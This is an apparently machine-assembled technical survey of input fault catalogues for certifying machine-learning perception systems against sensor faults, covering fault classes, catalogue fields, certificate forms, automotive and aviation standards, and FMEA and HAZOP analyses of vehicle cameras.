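# Input fault catalogues for certifying machine-learning systems against sensor faults

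## What an input fault catalogue is and what a certificate against it says

An input fault catalogue is a written list of the ways sensor data can go wrong before it reaches a machine-learning system, with limits on how severe each fault may be and how long it may last. Engineers draw one up when they want to certify the system, which means claiming, on the basis of tests or a proof, that it still does its job when a camera loses frames or a radar slips out of alignment. Such certification need not involve a public authority. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other organisations, uses the word just as broadly.

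They also point out that learned systems are awkward to certify because their behaviour depends mostly on data, rather than on instructions as in a conventional program. An engineer can find the line of code that handles a missing reading in a conventional controller, but a neural network has no such line. Somebody therefore has to decide which faulty inputs to try on it, and the catalogue records that decision.

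### How sensor data reaches a learned system

In a camera on an automated car, light passes through the lens and a mosaic of colour filters to an image sensor, which turns it into numbers. A dedicated processor then rebuilds the full-colour picture and suppresses noise before the frame reaches the neural network that looks for pedestrians. Every stage has its own faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) traces cracked lenses, failed colour filters, dead pixels, image-processing errors and lost data packets to the parts they come from. LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light and produces a cloud of points, loses range as its laser ages and loses points in fog. Radar loses signal when its amplifier degrades or when dirt and water collect on its cover.

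Calibration is a weakness that doesn't belong to any single component. The vehicle stores numbers that describe where each sensor points, and a knock to a mounting bracket makes those numbers wrong while every sensor still appears to work normally.

Many learned systems are used outside driving. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) study models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity from other measurements, such as heart rate from a wristband or the concentration of one chemical in a plant. The input to these models is a small table with one row per time step and one column per sensor channel. In both driving and virtual sensing, the model receives an array of numbers and usually no information about how they were produced.

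### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component or a whole system fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour. Possenti and colleagues explain that a fault may show up as an error, which may in turn lead to a failure. For example, a dead row of pixels is a fault, and the wrong values in the image are an error. If the car then fails to brake for a pedestrian whom those pixels would have shown, that is a failure. If the dead row crosses the sky instead, the error probably won't lead to a failure.

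Under two notes to the definition of failure reproduced in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, failure includes a reduced ability to do what the situation requires, and it can result from an incorrect specification. A fault catalogue is part of a specification, so a system can pass every entry in its catalogue and still fail in service because of a fault the catalogue doesn't list.

Delseny and colleagues note that definitions of "fault" and "error" differ between industries, and that "error" has a separate meaning in machine-learning theory, roughly the distance between the function a model has learned and the one it should have learned.

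"Fault" is harder to define. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, covers only hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Fog and low sun are not malfunctions, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with such conditions. Machine perception researchers mostly ignore this distinction. Possenti and colleagues also call both kinds of condition faults, because both corrupt the sensor's output. This is sensible from the model's side, because a grey patch hides a cyclist equally well whether condensation or a broken chip caused it. In this broader sense, a sensor fault is any condition, inside or outside the sensor, that makes the data differ from what a healthy sensor would deliver.

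### Four basic fault classes

Much of any catalogue reduces to a few simple operations on a reading. Here, xₜ is the healthy reading at time t and x′ₜ is what the model receives.

Dropout is the loss of a sensor's data. In the simplest version a mask multiplies the reading:

x′ₜ = mₜ · xₜ, where mₜ is 0 while the data is missing and 1 otherwise.

A dead sensor does not always output zeros. In Possenti and colleagues' fault-injection toolkit, a silent camera repeats its last healthy frame, a silent LiDAR gives an empty point cloud, and a silent radar gives an all-zero frame. Domajnko (2024), in *A review of fault types and analytical and hardware redundancy*, adds that a dead sensor may output a constant value or faint background noise. These variants are not interchangeable, because a very simple check catches an all-black image, while a frozen image of an empty street looks like valid input.

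Noise adds a random term:

x′ₜ = xₜ + εₜ, where εₜ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Here σ is the severity. *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Jombo, Zhang and Lu, 2024) lists inadequate grounding and electromagnetic interference among the causes.

Occlusion replaces part of the reading with whatever is in the way:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · c, where M is 1 in the covered region and 0 elsewhere, and c is the look of the covering.

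The share of the image covered is the natural measure of severity, but it leaves out position. Mud over the top corner of a windscreen camera's view tests the system differently from the same amount of mud over the crossing ahead. For their LiDAR illustration of a dirty window, Possenti and colleagues chose the one of 100 random patterns that hid the most distant points. That choice is fair for an illustration, and it shows how much patterns at one severity level can differ.

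Calibration drift adds an offset that grows slowly, or turns the whole coordinate frame:

x′ₜ = xₜ + bₜ, with bₜ creeping away from 0, or x′ₜ = R(θₜ) · xₜ, with R a rotation by a slowly growing angle θₜ.

A LiDAR that has turned by only one degree places an object 50 metres away nearly 0.9 metres to the side of its true position, which is a good part of a traffic lane. Drift is slow by definition, which is how Domajnko distinguishes it from bias, a constant offset that appears abruptly.

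Brandt and colleagues put ten operations of this kind on a common scale s, which runs from 0 (little or no effect) to 1. The operations include bias, noise, drift, multiplication by a wrong factor, clipping at a ceiling and sticking at one value. Every channel is first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. A bias fault is then x′ₜ = xₜ + 3s, and linear drift reaches the same offset of 3s by the end of the time window. The number 3 comes from a rule of thumb in anomaly detection. It suits a benchmark because it treats every dataset alike, but it is not enough for a certificate because it does not show whether a given pressure sensor ever drifts that far.

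### The fields of a catalogue entry

Suppose a supplier claims that its pedestrian detector is robust to camera noise. This claim is too vague to test. A tester would need to know how strong the noise is, whether it enters before or after the image processor (whose noise suppression would alter it), whether the detector is still receiving LiDAR data, and how many missed pedestrians count as a failure. Without these details, two laboratories could make different assumptions and correctly reach opposite verdicts. The table lists the nine fields that specify these details, with values invented for the example.

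| Field | What it settles | Camera noise, filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Affected sensor | Which sensor, and where in its data path | Forward camera, 8-bit image after the image processor |
| Mechanism | The physical or logical cause | Electronic noise in an overheated image sensor |
| Transformation | The formula that turns healthy data into faulty data | x + ε, fresh for each pixel and frame, clipped to 0–255 |
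| Severity range | The covered interval of the formula's parameters | σ from 0 to 20 grey levels |
| Time pattern | When the fault is present | Permanent, for the whole drive |
| Permitted co-occurrence | Which other faults may be present too | None; LiDAR and radar healthy |
| Assumed detection | What the system may already know about the fault | Nothing; no monitor reacts |
| Pass criterion | The measure and its threshold | Finds at least 95% of pedestrians within 40 m, at each σ |
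| Source for each number | Where the limits come from | σ: bench measurements at the highest rated temperature; 40 m: stopping distance in town; 95%: the system's safety requirement |

Now anyone with the test images can set σ to 20, count the pedestrians the system detects, and refute the claim if the count is too low. The entry also makes clear that the claim does not cover σ = 25, striped noise, or a noisy camera in the rain.

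A catalogue entry needs to state a fault's mechanism as well as its transformation, because the mechanism determines the time pattern. A momentary loss of packets and a crashed driver can both interrupt the data, but the crash lasts until someone restarts the sensor. ISO 26262 sorts faults into permanent, intermittent and transient ones. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives a transient example, a single bit in the sensor data flipped by electromagnetic interference. An entry also needs units, because a delay counted in frames lasts longer on a slower sensor. The most severe timing fault in the toolkit of Possenti and colleagues delivers a frame eight frames late, which means 0.8 seconds for a camera running at ten frames a second and 2 seconds for a radar running at four.

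Co-occurrence and detection depend on each other. In an example from ISO's vocabulary, a system compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state when they differ by 5 °C or more. The check catches one sensor drifting alone, but if both drift the same way, the difference stays under 5 °C and the system keeps running on two wrong readings. An entry that assumes detection therefore has to name the detector and the cases it misses, or the entry will exclude the most dangerous ones.

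Brandt and colleagues call a model robust if changing its input does not move its output beyond a given tolerance. A model that performs poorly can easily pass this criterion if its output is steady, so a safety claim normally needs an absolute threshold, such as the 95% in the table.

Few sources give the numbers a catalogue needs. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests taking σ from the sensor's datasheet, where robotics engineers routinely find it. But a datasheet describes a working sensor, so its σ is a sound lower end of the range for a noise fault and is little help in setting the upper end.

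### Worst-case and probabilistic certificates

A certificate extends the claim about camera noise to every entry in the catalogue. Let K be the set of listed fault classes, Sₖ the declared severity range of class k, and P(k, θ) the system's performance when fault k is present at severity θ. In its worst-case form the certificate is the claim that

P(k, θ) ≥ τ for every k in K and every θ in Sₖ,

where τ is the threshold from the pass criterion. One severity at which performance drops below τ refutes it, however rarely that severity occurs.

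"Every" here means every fault, not every scene. P is usually an average over test scenes, so a detector can satisfy the formula and still miss the same pedestrian under every fault. Much of the machine-learning literature applies "every" more strictly. In *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), worst-case robustness at a given input means that the model is correct on that input and on every input within a set distance of it.

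A worst-case certificate cannot average over severities. Brandt and colleagues report both the mean error over all their faults and the lowest severity at which any single fault on any channel makes the model no better than always guessing the training average. Only the second measure bears on a worst-case certificate, because a model may have a low mean error and still fail at low severity on one channel.

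The probabilistic form tolerates a small share of failures:

Pr[P(k, θ) < τ] ≤ κ, with k and θ drawn from a distribution D over faults.

The case for it is that a worst-case demand treats all disturbances alike and so, according to *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), tends to overcompensate for rare events. That paper asks only that most disturbances do no harm. *PRoA* (2022) carries the idea over from small pixel changes to transformations with a parameter θ, which is just the shape of a catalogue entry, and treats the two forms as equivalent when the tolerance is zero. (Strictly, failures to which D gives no probability at all would still get through.)

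Whether a system passes then depends on D. Suppose the detector in the table falls short only when σ exceeds 19. It fails the worst-case certificate. If σ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20, the failing share is 5%, and with κ at 5% the detector passes. In a fleet of ageing cameras, a quarter of which run above 19, the same detector has a failing share of 25% and fails. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (2007), a paper from control engineering, warns that robustness depends critically on the assumed distribution, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) starts from the problem that the distribution may be unknown. Even if D is known, a finite number of trials can support the claim that the failing share is at most κ only at some level of confidence, which must also be declared.

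The worst-case form needs only the ends of each range, not D, so it is easier to support when nobody has counted how often faults occur, which is usually the case. It still involves probability, though, because normally distributed noise has no upper bound. The 2020 paper on reinforcement learning observes that full robustness would therefore mean preparing for infinite deviations, and proposes a cut-off at 2σ, which covers about 95% of readings. That may be acceptable for a single reading, but in an image of a million pixels, about 45,000 values would lie outside the cut-off in every frame. The 2007 paper also argues, more generally, that a worst-case design cannot always be "all encompassing" and that engineers tend to overlook the remaining risk.

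### Three ways in which the fault space is open

Both forms of the certificate cover only the declared faults. The fault space, the set of all faults that could reach the system, is larger and has no natural limit in three respects.

The list of possible fault types is open-ended. Jombo and colleagues list nine types of sensor fault, Domajnko seven, and Brandt and colleagues ten, and the longer lists do not simply add to the shorter ones. Jombo and colleagues include crosstalk, where a sensor responds to something it should not measure, and hysteresis, where the output depends on past input. Neither is among the ten that Brandt and colleagues list. Domajnko includes wrong gain, which Jombo and colleagues do not. These lists cover simple sensors that engineers have studied for decades. Cameras and LiDARs can fail in many more ways.

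Some faults, such as noise, drift and delay, also have no natural upper limit on severity, whereas an occlusion can cover at most the whole image. Deciding when a fault is so severe that the sensor should be switched off, rather than the system being expected to tolerate it, is a matter of judgement. Possenti and colleagues grade most of their faults from mild to extreme, but state that they have not calibrated the grades against measurements of degraded hardware.

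The number of tests grows rapidly when faults can combine, and further when they can occur at different times. Brandt and colleagues disturb one channel at a time. On their chemical-plant dataset, with 33 channels, ten faults and 20 severities, that makes 6,600 tests. Allowing two channels to fail together gives about 21 million, and this still assumes that both faults last for the whole time window, whereas real faults start and stop. A cracked lens may let in moisture months later, and the crack and the condensation together scatter light in ways that neither does alone. Possenti and colleagues, who use this example, know of no systematic catalogue of such interactions. Their toolkit contains nine ready-made combinations among its 94 routines, and otherwise applies at most one fault to each frame.

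## What standards and audit schemes require

The main safety standards and regulations require developers to deal with sensor faults, and several give examples. None of those discussed here provides a ready-made list of faults with limits, so the developer (the "applicant" in aviation) has to write one. Some documents give more guidance than others. For road vehicles, the developer first has to work out which of two standards covers each fault, and the division between them is not always clear.

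### ISO 26262 and malfunctioning electronics

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 first identify the hazards that malfunctioning electronics could cause, such as the vehicle failing to brake. They rate each hazard by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation comes up and how easily someone could still avoid the accident. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. "Severity" in ISO 26262 refers to the injuries, so using the word for the size of a fault can confuse readers unless it is defined.

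The hardware analysis, which comes later, covers sensor faults. An annex to the hardware part lists typical sensor failure modes: the reading can be out of range, offset, stuck at a plausible value, or oscillating. These suit a pressure sensor well enough. For a camera, "stuck" could mean one dead pixel or a frozen frame, and the annex doesn't specify how large an offset must be to count as a fault.

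Engineers then estimate a failure rate for each failure mode and check how much of the total their safety mechanisms catch. One of the measures is the single-point fault metric:

SPFM = 1 − λᵤ / λ

Here λ is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, and λᵤ is the rate of failures that can lead directly to a hazard because no mechanism catches them. At level D the target is at least 99%, so if the hardware fails 100 times in a billion hours, at most one of those failures may go uncaught. The metric covers only the failure modes that somebody listed, and it doesn't test whether the list is complete. An unlisted mode is assigned no share of λ, so it doesn't affect the result.

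The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, still applied in 2026, but ISO was preparing a third edition. ISO's members were reviewing the draft of Part 6 in the middle of the year, and ISO gave 14 October as the date for the same stage of Part 8.

### ISO 21448 and its four scenario areas

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (current edition 2022), is the companion standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. It deals with "functional insufficiencies", meaning an inadequate specification or components that work but cannot perform well enough. It is not meant for functions such as airbags and stability control, for which ISO says well-trusted methods already exist.

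The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves safely in them:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

If nobody on the team has thought about low sun reflected from a wet road, and the car's pedestrian detector fails in those conditions, the scenario lies in area 3. When a test drive exposes the failure, the scenario moves to area 2. The engineers then add a cross-check against the radar and repeat the test until the car passes, which moves the scenario to area 1. Much of the work under ISO 21448 consists of such moves. Driving cannot show that area 3 is empty, so the developer must argue that the risk left in it is acceptable, which requires some estimate of what remains undiscovered.

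The closest equivalent to a catalogue entry in ISO 21448 is the "triggering condition", a feature of a scenario, such as glare, that sets off hazardous behaviour. The standard gives examples of triggering conditions and methods for finding more, but no closed list and no limits on their severity. The operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer specifies that the system will work, determines how thick a fog the system must handle. A developer can therefore legitimately remove a difficult fault from the catalogue by narrowing the domain, provided that the car can detect when it has left the domain.

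A second edition is some way off. ISO had it at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

### Faults that fall between the two standards

The 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448, now withdrawn, explicitly excluded faults covered by ISO 26262. Different teams often do the analyses for the two standards, and some faults fall outside what either team considers its job. This can happen even though the exclusion leaves no formal gap, since one standard can cover whatever the other does not.

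If a stone cracks a camera lens and the lens later mists over inside, two teams can each apply their standard sensibly and both omit the misted lens. An engineer looking for malfunctioning electronics may find nothing to record, because the image sensor, wiring and software all still work. Under ISO 21448, condensation on the outside of a windscreen would be an obvious triggering condition, much like fog. But an analyst who assumes the camera is intact and sealed has no reason to list condensation inside it, because none could form there.

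A camera lens cracked by a stone arguably falls under ISO 26262, because the lens is part of the camera and the crack is therefore a fault in an electronic component. It could also fall under ISO 21448, on the argument that a lens unable to survive a stone was badly specified. Either classification is acceptable as long as someone adopts it.

The same uncertainty affects a radar that a kerb has knocked out of alignment and a LiDAR whose laser has weakened with age but is still within tolerance. The weak laser is especially difficult because it may pass every electronic check and work well enough in clear air, while light fog may be harmless to a new LiDAR. The hazard appears only when the aged laser operates in fog. A single catalogue for both standards avoids this uncertainty if each entry names the team responsible for it. Possenti and colleagues, for instance, map their fault taxonomy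 onto both standards.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. For learned components, it covers outputs that are not good enough as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. Developers must describe the inputs that the component has to handle, derive safety requirements from that description, and argue with evidence that the component meets them. Sensor faults would go in the description of the inputs, which the developer writes.

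If the developer leaves a stuck camera frame out of that description, no requirement will cover it, and probably no test will either. Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, points out in slides on machine learning that without specified requirements, confidence in the model depends heavily on how adequate the testing is.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, gives developers more help with listing sensor faults. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. Much of the text consists of prompts, which are topics for the safety case to address. They range from mandatory to recommended and include ways in which sensors degrade or lose calibration. A developer who thinks a required prompt does not apply must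 explain why, and an independent assessor reviews the case.

A prompt in UL 4600 is weaker than a catalogue entry because it leaves the severity of the fault to the developer. A developer prompted to consider a misaligned sensor still chooses whether to test half a degree of misalignment or three degrees. UL 4600 also sets no performance thresholds. However, a team cannot simply forget a fault that appears among the prompts, and for a misted lens that reminder might have been enough.

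### Aviation: from DO-178C to rules for machine learning

Aircraft software has had a robustness requirement for decades. DO-178C, the main standard for such software, defines robustness as the extent to which a program continues to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. According to Delseny and colleagues, developers show robustness by writing requirements for the abnormal cases, checking that the design and code include the protective mechanisms, and then running tests with invalid values, failed inputs and overflowing timers.

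An engineer working with an airspeed sensor knows the lowest and highest speeds the aircraft can reach, and can write a requirement to reject readings outside that range. Nobody can write the corresponding requirement for an image of a pedestrian, because there is no practical way to specify which images are abnormal. Delseny and colleagues conclude that existing certification practice still applies "as far as the perturbations can be defined". Where they can't be defined, developers must test the model against unspecified conditions.

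Sensor faults such as dropout and calibration drift can be defined, even for a camera, and every well-written catalogue entry brings one more fault within reach of ordinary certification practice. The paper cautions that random testing still depends on the analyst's choices, because a person defines the structure and size of the domain from which perturbations are drawn, and that domain only approximates real conditions. The paper also argues that the effort should match the risk. Advisory functions could come first, and for critical functions developers would have to quantify how much a lack of robustness reduces the reliability of the whole system.

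The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has turned these ideas into objectives for applicants. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them, treats stability and robustness separately. For stability, the applicant tests the model against expected fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise. For robustness, the applicant tests it against adverse conditions such as snow and fog, out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data), and inputs designed to mislead it. The applicant defines the acceptable levels, since they generally depend on the use, but the size of the perturbations in the stability tests should be representative of the operational design domain. This rules out a noise test with an unrealistically low σ, at least if the assessor knows how noisy the sensor is.

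The concept paper also has objectives for the completeness of verification. One approach it suggests is to divide the parameter space of the operational design domain into small boxes and check that the data and the model's stability are adequate in each. The number of boxes soon becomes a problem, since ten parameters with five intervals each give nearly 10 million. The boxes cover sensor faults only if the applicant has made them parameters of the domain. Otherwise, the applicant can fill every box with data from healthy sensors. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) notes that EASA specifies properties for the operational design domain but gives developers no guidance on its format or how to write it.

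None of this is binding yet. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present. Comments on it closed on 12 August.

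The industry's own standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have worked on it together since 2019. It is numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Their slides for the American regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

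According to the slides, the first issue will cover only models that finish learning before they enter service, and only functions up to assurance level C, whose failure would have major but not hazardous or catastrophic consequences. The slides also class sensors, along with graphics processors and data links, as random hardware. This implies that engineers would describe sensor faults by failure rates, as they do for other electronics. Failure rates suit fog much less well than they suit a chip that burns out, because fog affects every camera at once. If two cameras fail independently, each once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, but that figure does not apply to fog. The catalogue will understate such shared causes unless the system-level analysis picks them up.

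### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. This covers a broken sensor as well as bad weather. The article suggests redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as a way to meet the requirement, but it lists no fault classes and sets no threshold that a test laboratory could apply. It is more specific about attacks, including the poisoning of training data and inputs crafted to deceive a model.

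Elsewhere the Act requires providers to manage "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks. This phrase may be more useful for a fault catalogue, because if published taxonomies list condensation inside a lens, a provider will find it hard to argue that it was unforeseeable.

EU lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in the water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation.

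Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The Act instead obliges lawmakers to take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those sectors. EASA presents its proposed specifications as a response to these requirements. For cars and aircraft, which have the most developed literature on sensor faults, the duty will therefore apply through sector rules, and the aviation rules are unfinished.

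### ISO/IEC 24029 and the TÜV AUSTRIA audit catalogue

ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove a property instead of testing it. In both parts, the user first states what the network must withstand. A formal method can then prove that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input in a given domain. The user has to supply this domain, which is equivalent to the severity range of a catalogue entry.

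In 2021 the inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA and the Johannes Kepler University Linz published an audit catalogue for machine learning. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) uses "certification" more narrowly than Delseny and colleagues do, to mean confirmation by an independent third party that a system meets precisely defined requirements. The catalogue covers software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. It applies only to supervised learning in low-risk applications. Winter, Eder and colleagues said that fully autonomous robots sharing a workspace with people were still some time away from certification.

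Winter and colleagues also state that most machine learning assumes the training data and the data the model receives in use come from the same unchanging real-world process. A failing sensor breaks that assumption because it changes the process that produces the data, even if the scene in front of the camera stays the same. A good test score obtained with healthy sensors is therefore weak evidence of performance with a damaged one.

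A later white paper on the scheme, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (2025), reports on its use in practice. The audit is now based on a statistically defined application domain, a minimum performance that depends on the risk, and a test on independently sampled data. The auditors often found poorly defined domains and no controls for gradual changes in the data. Both findings matter for fault catalogues, which need to cover gradual changes such as calibration drift.

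Independent sampling gives an unbiased estimate of average performance, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. If a camera fault affects one image in 10,000 and auditors draw 5,000 images at random, the chance that the sample contains no faulty image is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. To test how the system handles the fault, auditors have to add faulty images on purpose, and they need a catalogue to know which faults to include.

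### The documents compared on four questions

The table leaves out ED-324/ARP6983, since its text may still change.

| Document | Fault classes named | Severity ranges | Evidence of completeness | Updates after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Typical failure modes of simple sensors | None | Coverage of the listed failure modes | Field monitoring of safety incidents |
| ISO 21448 | Examples of triggering conditions | None | Argument that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable | Monitoring during operation |
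| ISO/PAS 8800 | Left to the developer | None | Safety argument for the learned component | Measures during operation |
| UL 4600 | Many, as prompts | None | Answers to the prompts, with independent review | Safety indicators and revision of the safety case |
| DO-178C | General kinds of abnormal input | Taken from the software requirements | Tests for every requirement | Left to other aviation rules |
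| EASA concept paper | Examples such as sensor noise, snow and fog | Applicant's choice, representative of the domain | Coverage of the operational design domain | Monitoring, and new verification after certain changes |
| EU AI Act | None | None | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks | Monitoring by the provider |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Left to the user | User's choice | Proof within the chosen domain | No duty |
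| TÜV AUSTRIA scheme | Left to the definition of the domain | Left to the definition of the domain | Statistical test on independent samples | Controls for drift |

Leaving severity ranges out of a standard is reasonable, because a noise limit that is right for a parking camera could be dangerously low for a motorway camera. However, two suppliers can then follow the same document and both claim conformity, even if one tests noise up to σ = 5 and the other up to σ = 20. A buyer who wants to compare their products has to read the catalogues.

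DO-178C requires the developer to show that the tests cover every requirement, a demanding but finite task. If the requirements omit a fault, full coverage will not reveal it. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require the developer to consider what the list might have missed. That is closer to what a fault catalogue needs, but the developer's answer is an argument, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether it is convincing.

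Most of the documents rely on monitoring after deployment. In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA includes performance monitoring and robustness testing in the evidence it expects. Monitoring finds a fault only if someone records its effects. A slightly misaligned radar may make a car brake late for months without causing an incident, and a process that begins with incident reports will not detect the fault during that time.

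Changes to the product are another reason to reopen a catalogue. A table in Issue 02 of the concept paper lists which objectives apply again when an approved model is moved to a new airport, given a new function, or produced with different development software. In all three cases EASA wants the applicant to repeat the stability and robustness checks. For a change of computing hardware, it expects no new checks on the trained model, but the applicant has to verify both properties for the version that runs on the new hardware. The table has no column for a change of sensor, although a new camera may well introduce new faults and change the limits for existing ones.

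## Lists made by analysing sensors and reviewing the literature

The standards leave the list of faults to the developer. Engineers can write much of it before they run the learned system. They go through a sensor part by part, or the system function by function, and ask what could go wrong. They also collect faults that others have described.

### FMEA of a vehicle camera

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a device can fail and work out the causes and effects. They then rank the failures by risk, which combines how likely a failure is with how much harm it does, and choose remedies for the riskiest.

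Ceccarelli and Secci, in *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, applied this method to a car's front camera, which sends images to a machine-learning system. They call the entries in their list failures because each is a failure of the camera, but each is also a sensor fault for the neural network that receives the image.

They divided the camera into a lens, a body, a mosaic of colour filters (the Bayer filter), an image sensor and an image processor. In each block of four pixels, two record green, one red and one blue, and the image processor estimates the colours that each pixel lacks, a step called demosaicing. An analyst who knows this can predict that the picture will come out blocky and greenish if demosaicing fails, because half the filters are green.

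Going through the five components in this way, and checking the result against the literature, gave them 26 named failures.

| Where it occurs | Failures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lens only | Wrong brightness, blur, broken lens, broken vibration reduction, dirt, flare, rain | 7 |
| Lens and body | Salt water, condensation, heat, ice, sand, water, wind | 7 |
| Body only | Electrical overload | 1 |
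| Bayer filter | Filter not working | 1 |
| Image sensor | Banding (parallel lines), bright lines, dead pixels, spots of dust | 4 |
| Image processor | No action at all; missing or incomplete demosaicing, noise reduction, sharpening, lens-distortion correction or colour-fringe correction | 6 |

More than half of the failures involve the lens, which is where rain, mud and gravel hit the camera. Several, such as rain and flare, can occur without a defect in the camera, so the list already includes what would count as triggering conditions under ISO 21448.

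Ceccarelli and Secci describe each failure in a short notation that gives the component, what goes into it, what comes out, and the effect on the camera's output. A broken lens is

BRLE(lens, light, light): altered image

because light still enters and leaves the lens, but the picture is wrong. An image processor that has stopped responding is

NOACT(ISP, raw, none): no image

where ISP stands for image signal processor. It receives raw data and delivers nothing. Some failures need several lines. Heat can disturb the lens, spoil the image inside the body or stop the camera altogether, so it has three. The 26 failures take up 35 lines, of which 27 end in an altered image and eight in no image.

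The entry "No image" does not specify whether the neural network receives a black frame or a frozen one. The notation also does not record severity or timing, so one dead pixel gets the same entry as 500, and mist that clears in a minute gets the same entry as mist that lasts all winter.

Ceccarelli and Secci could not credibly rate the failures by risk because they had no reference data. They tried to compensate by feeding altered images to object detectors and a simulated car. A risk rating depends on both how much harm a fault does and how often it happens, and such tests can measure only the harm.

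They nevertheless had to judge how often some failures occur. They left wind damage and bright lines out of their simulations because they believed both to be very rare in vehicle cameras. They may well be right, but LiDAR lasers cause the bright lines by damaging the image sensor, so the lines could stop being rare if many more cars carry LiDARs.

Ceccarelli and Secci omitted other failures for practical reasons. Three produce no image. Three more (salt water, heat and sand) can alter the image in so many ways that no single simulation would represent them. Lens distortion didn't apply, because the test images did not come from a wide-angle camera. They also merged broken vibration reduction with blur, and dust on the image sensor with dirt on the lens, because the pictures look alike. That left 15 of the 26 failures in the simulation software, so anyone who uses it as a ready-made catalogue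 will miss some that the analysis identified.

### Faults outside the five components

The list covers faults only up to the point where the image leaves the processor. Its five components do not include the mounting bracket, the data cable or the clock that timestamps each frame, and it has no entry for a camera that points the wrong way, a link that loses packets, or a frame that arrives late. The closest it comes is a remark that the image may freeze if the correction of lens distortion fails.

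The analysts could have found all of these faults with FMEA if they had drawn a sixth box labelled "data link" and considered how it could fail. They would probably have listed loss, delay and repetition within a few minutes. FMEA helps analysts work out how each box in the drawing can fail, but it offers little help in deciding which boxes to draw.

The drawing can also include parts that a particular camera lacks. Ceccarelli and Secci, for example, consider the loss of zoom, focusing and vibration reduction. A car maker whose camera has a fixed lens should delete those entries and ideally record why, so that nobody later mistakes the gap for an oversight.

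### HAZOP guidewords for perception

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what a system is supposed to deliver. Chemical engineers developed it for flows through pipes. They took the flow at some point in a plant and applied a fixed set of guidewords to it, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Each guideword gave a deviation from the intended flow, and the engineers then looked for its causes and consequences.

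Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted the method to machine perception. An earlier version for software used fewer guidewords because it dealt with simple values, such as a single number. Images contain far more information, so Molloy and McDermid went back to the original 11 guidewords, dropped "before" and "after", and added "intermittent" for an object that the system finds, loses and finds again.

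The analysts apply the guidewords at the point where the perception system passes its picture of the surroundings to the software that selects the car's actions. That software relies on the picture because it has nothing else to check it against. The analysts look for differences between the picture and the real scene that are serious enough to cause an unsafe decision.

The table applies some of their guidewords to one function, detecting a pedestrian. The sensor faults in the third column are examples, and the last column compares them with Ceccarelli and Secci's list.

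| Guideword | What happens to the pedestrian | A sensor fault that could cause it | On the camera list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The system does not find her | Ice covers the lens | Yes |
| Other than | The system takes her for a post | The image is blurred | Yes |
| As well as | A second pedestrian appears beside her | An old frame is mixed into the new one | No |
| Reverse | She seems to walk away from the road | Two frames arrive in the wrong order | No |
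| Late | The system finds her too late to brake | Frames arrive 0.8 seconds late | No |
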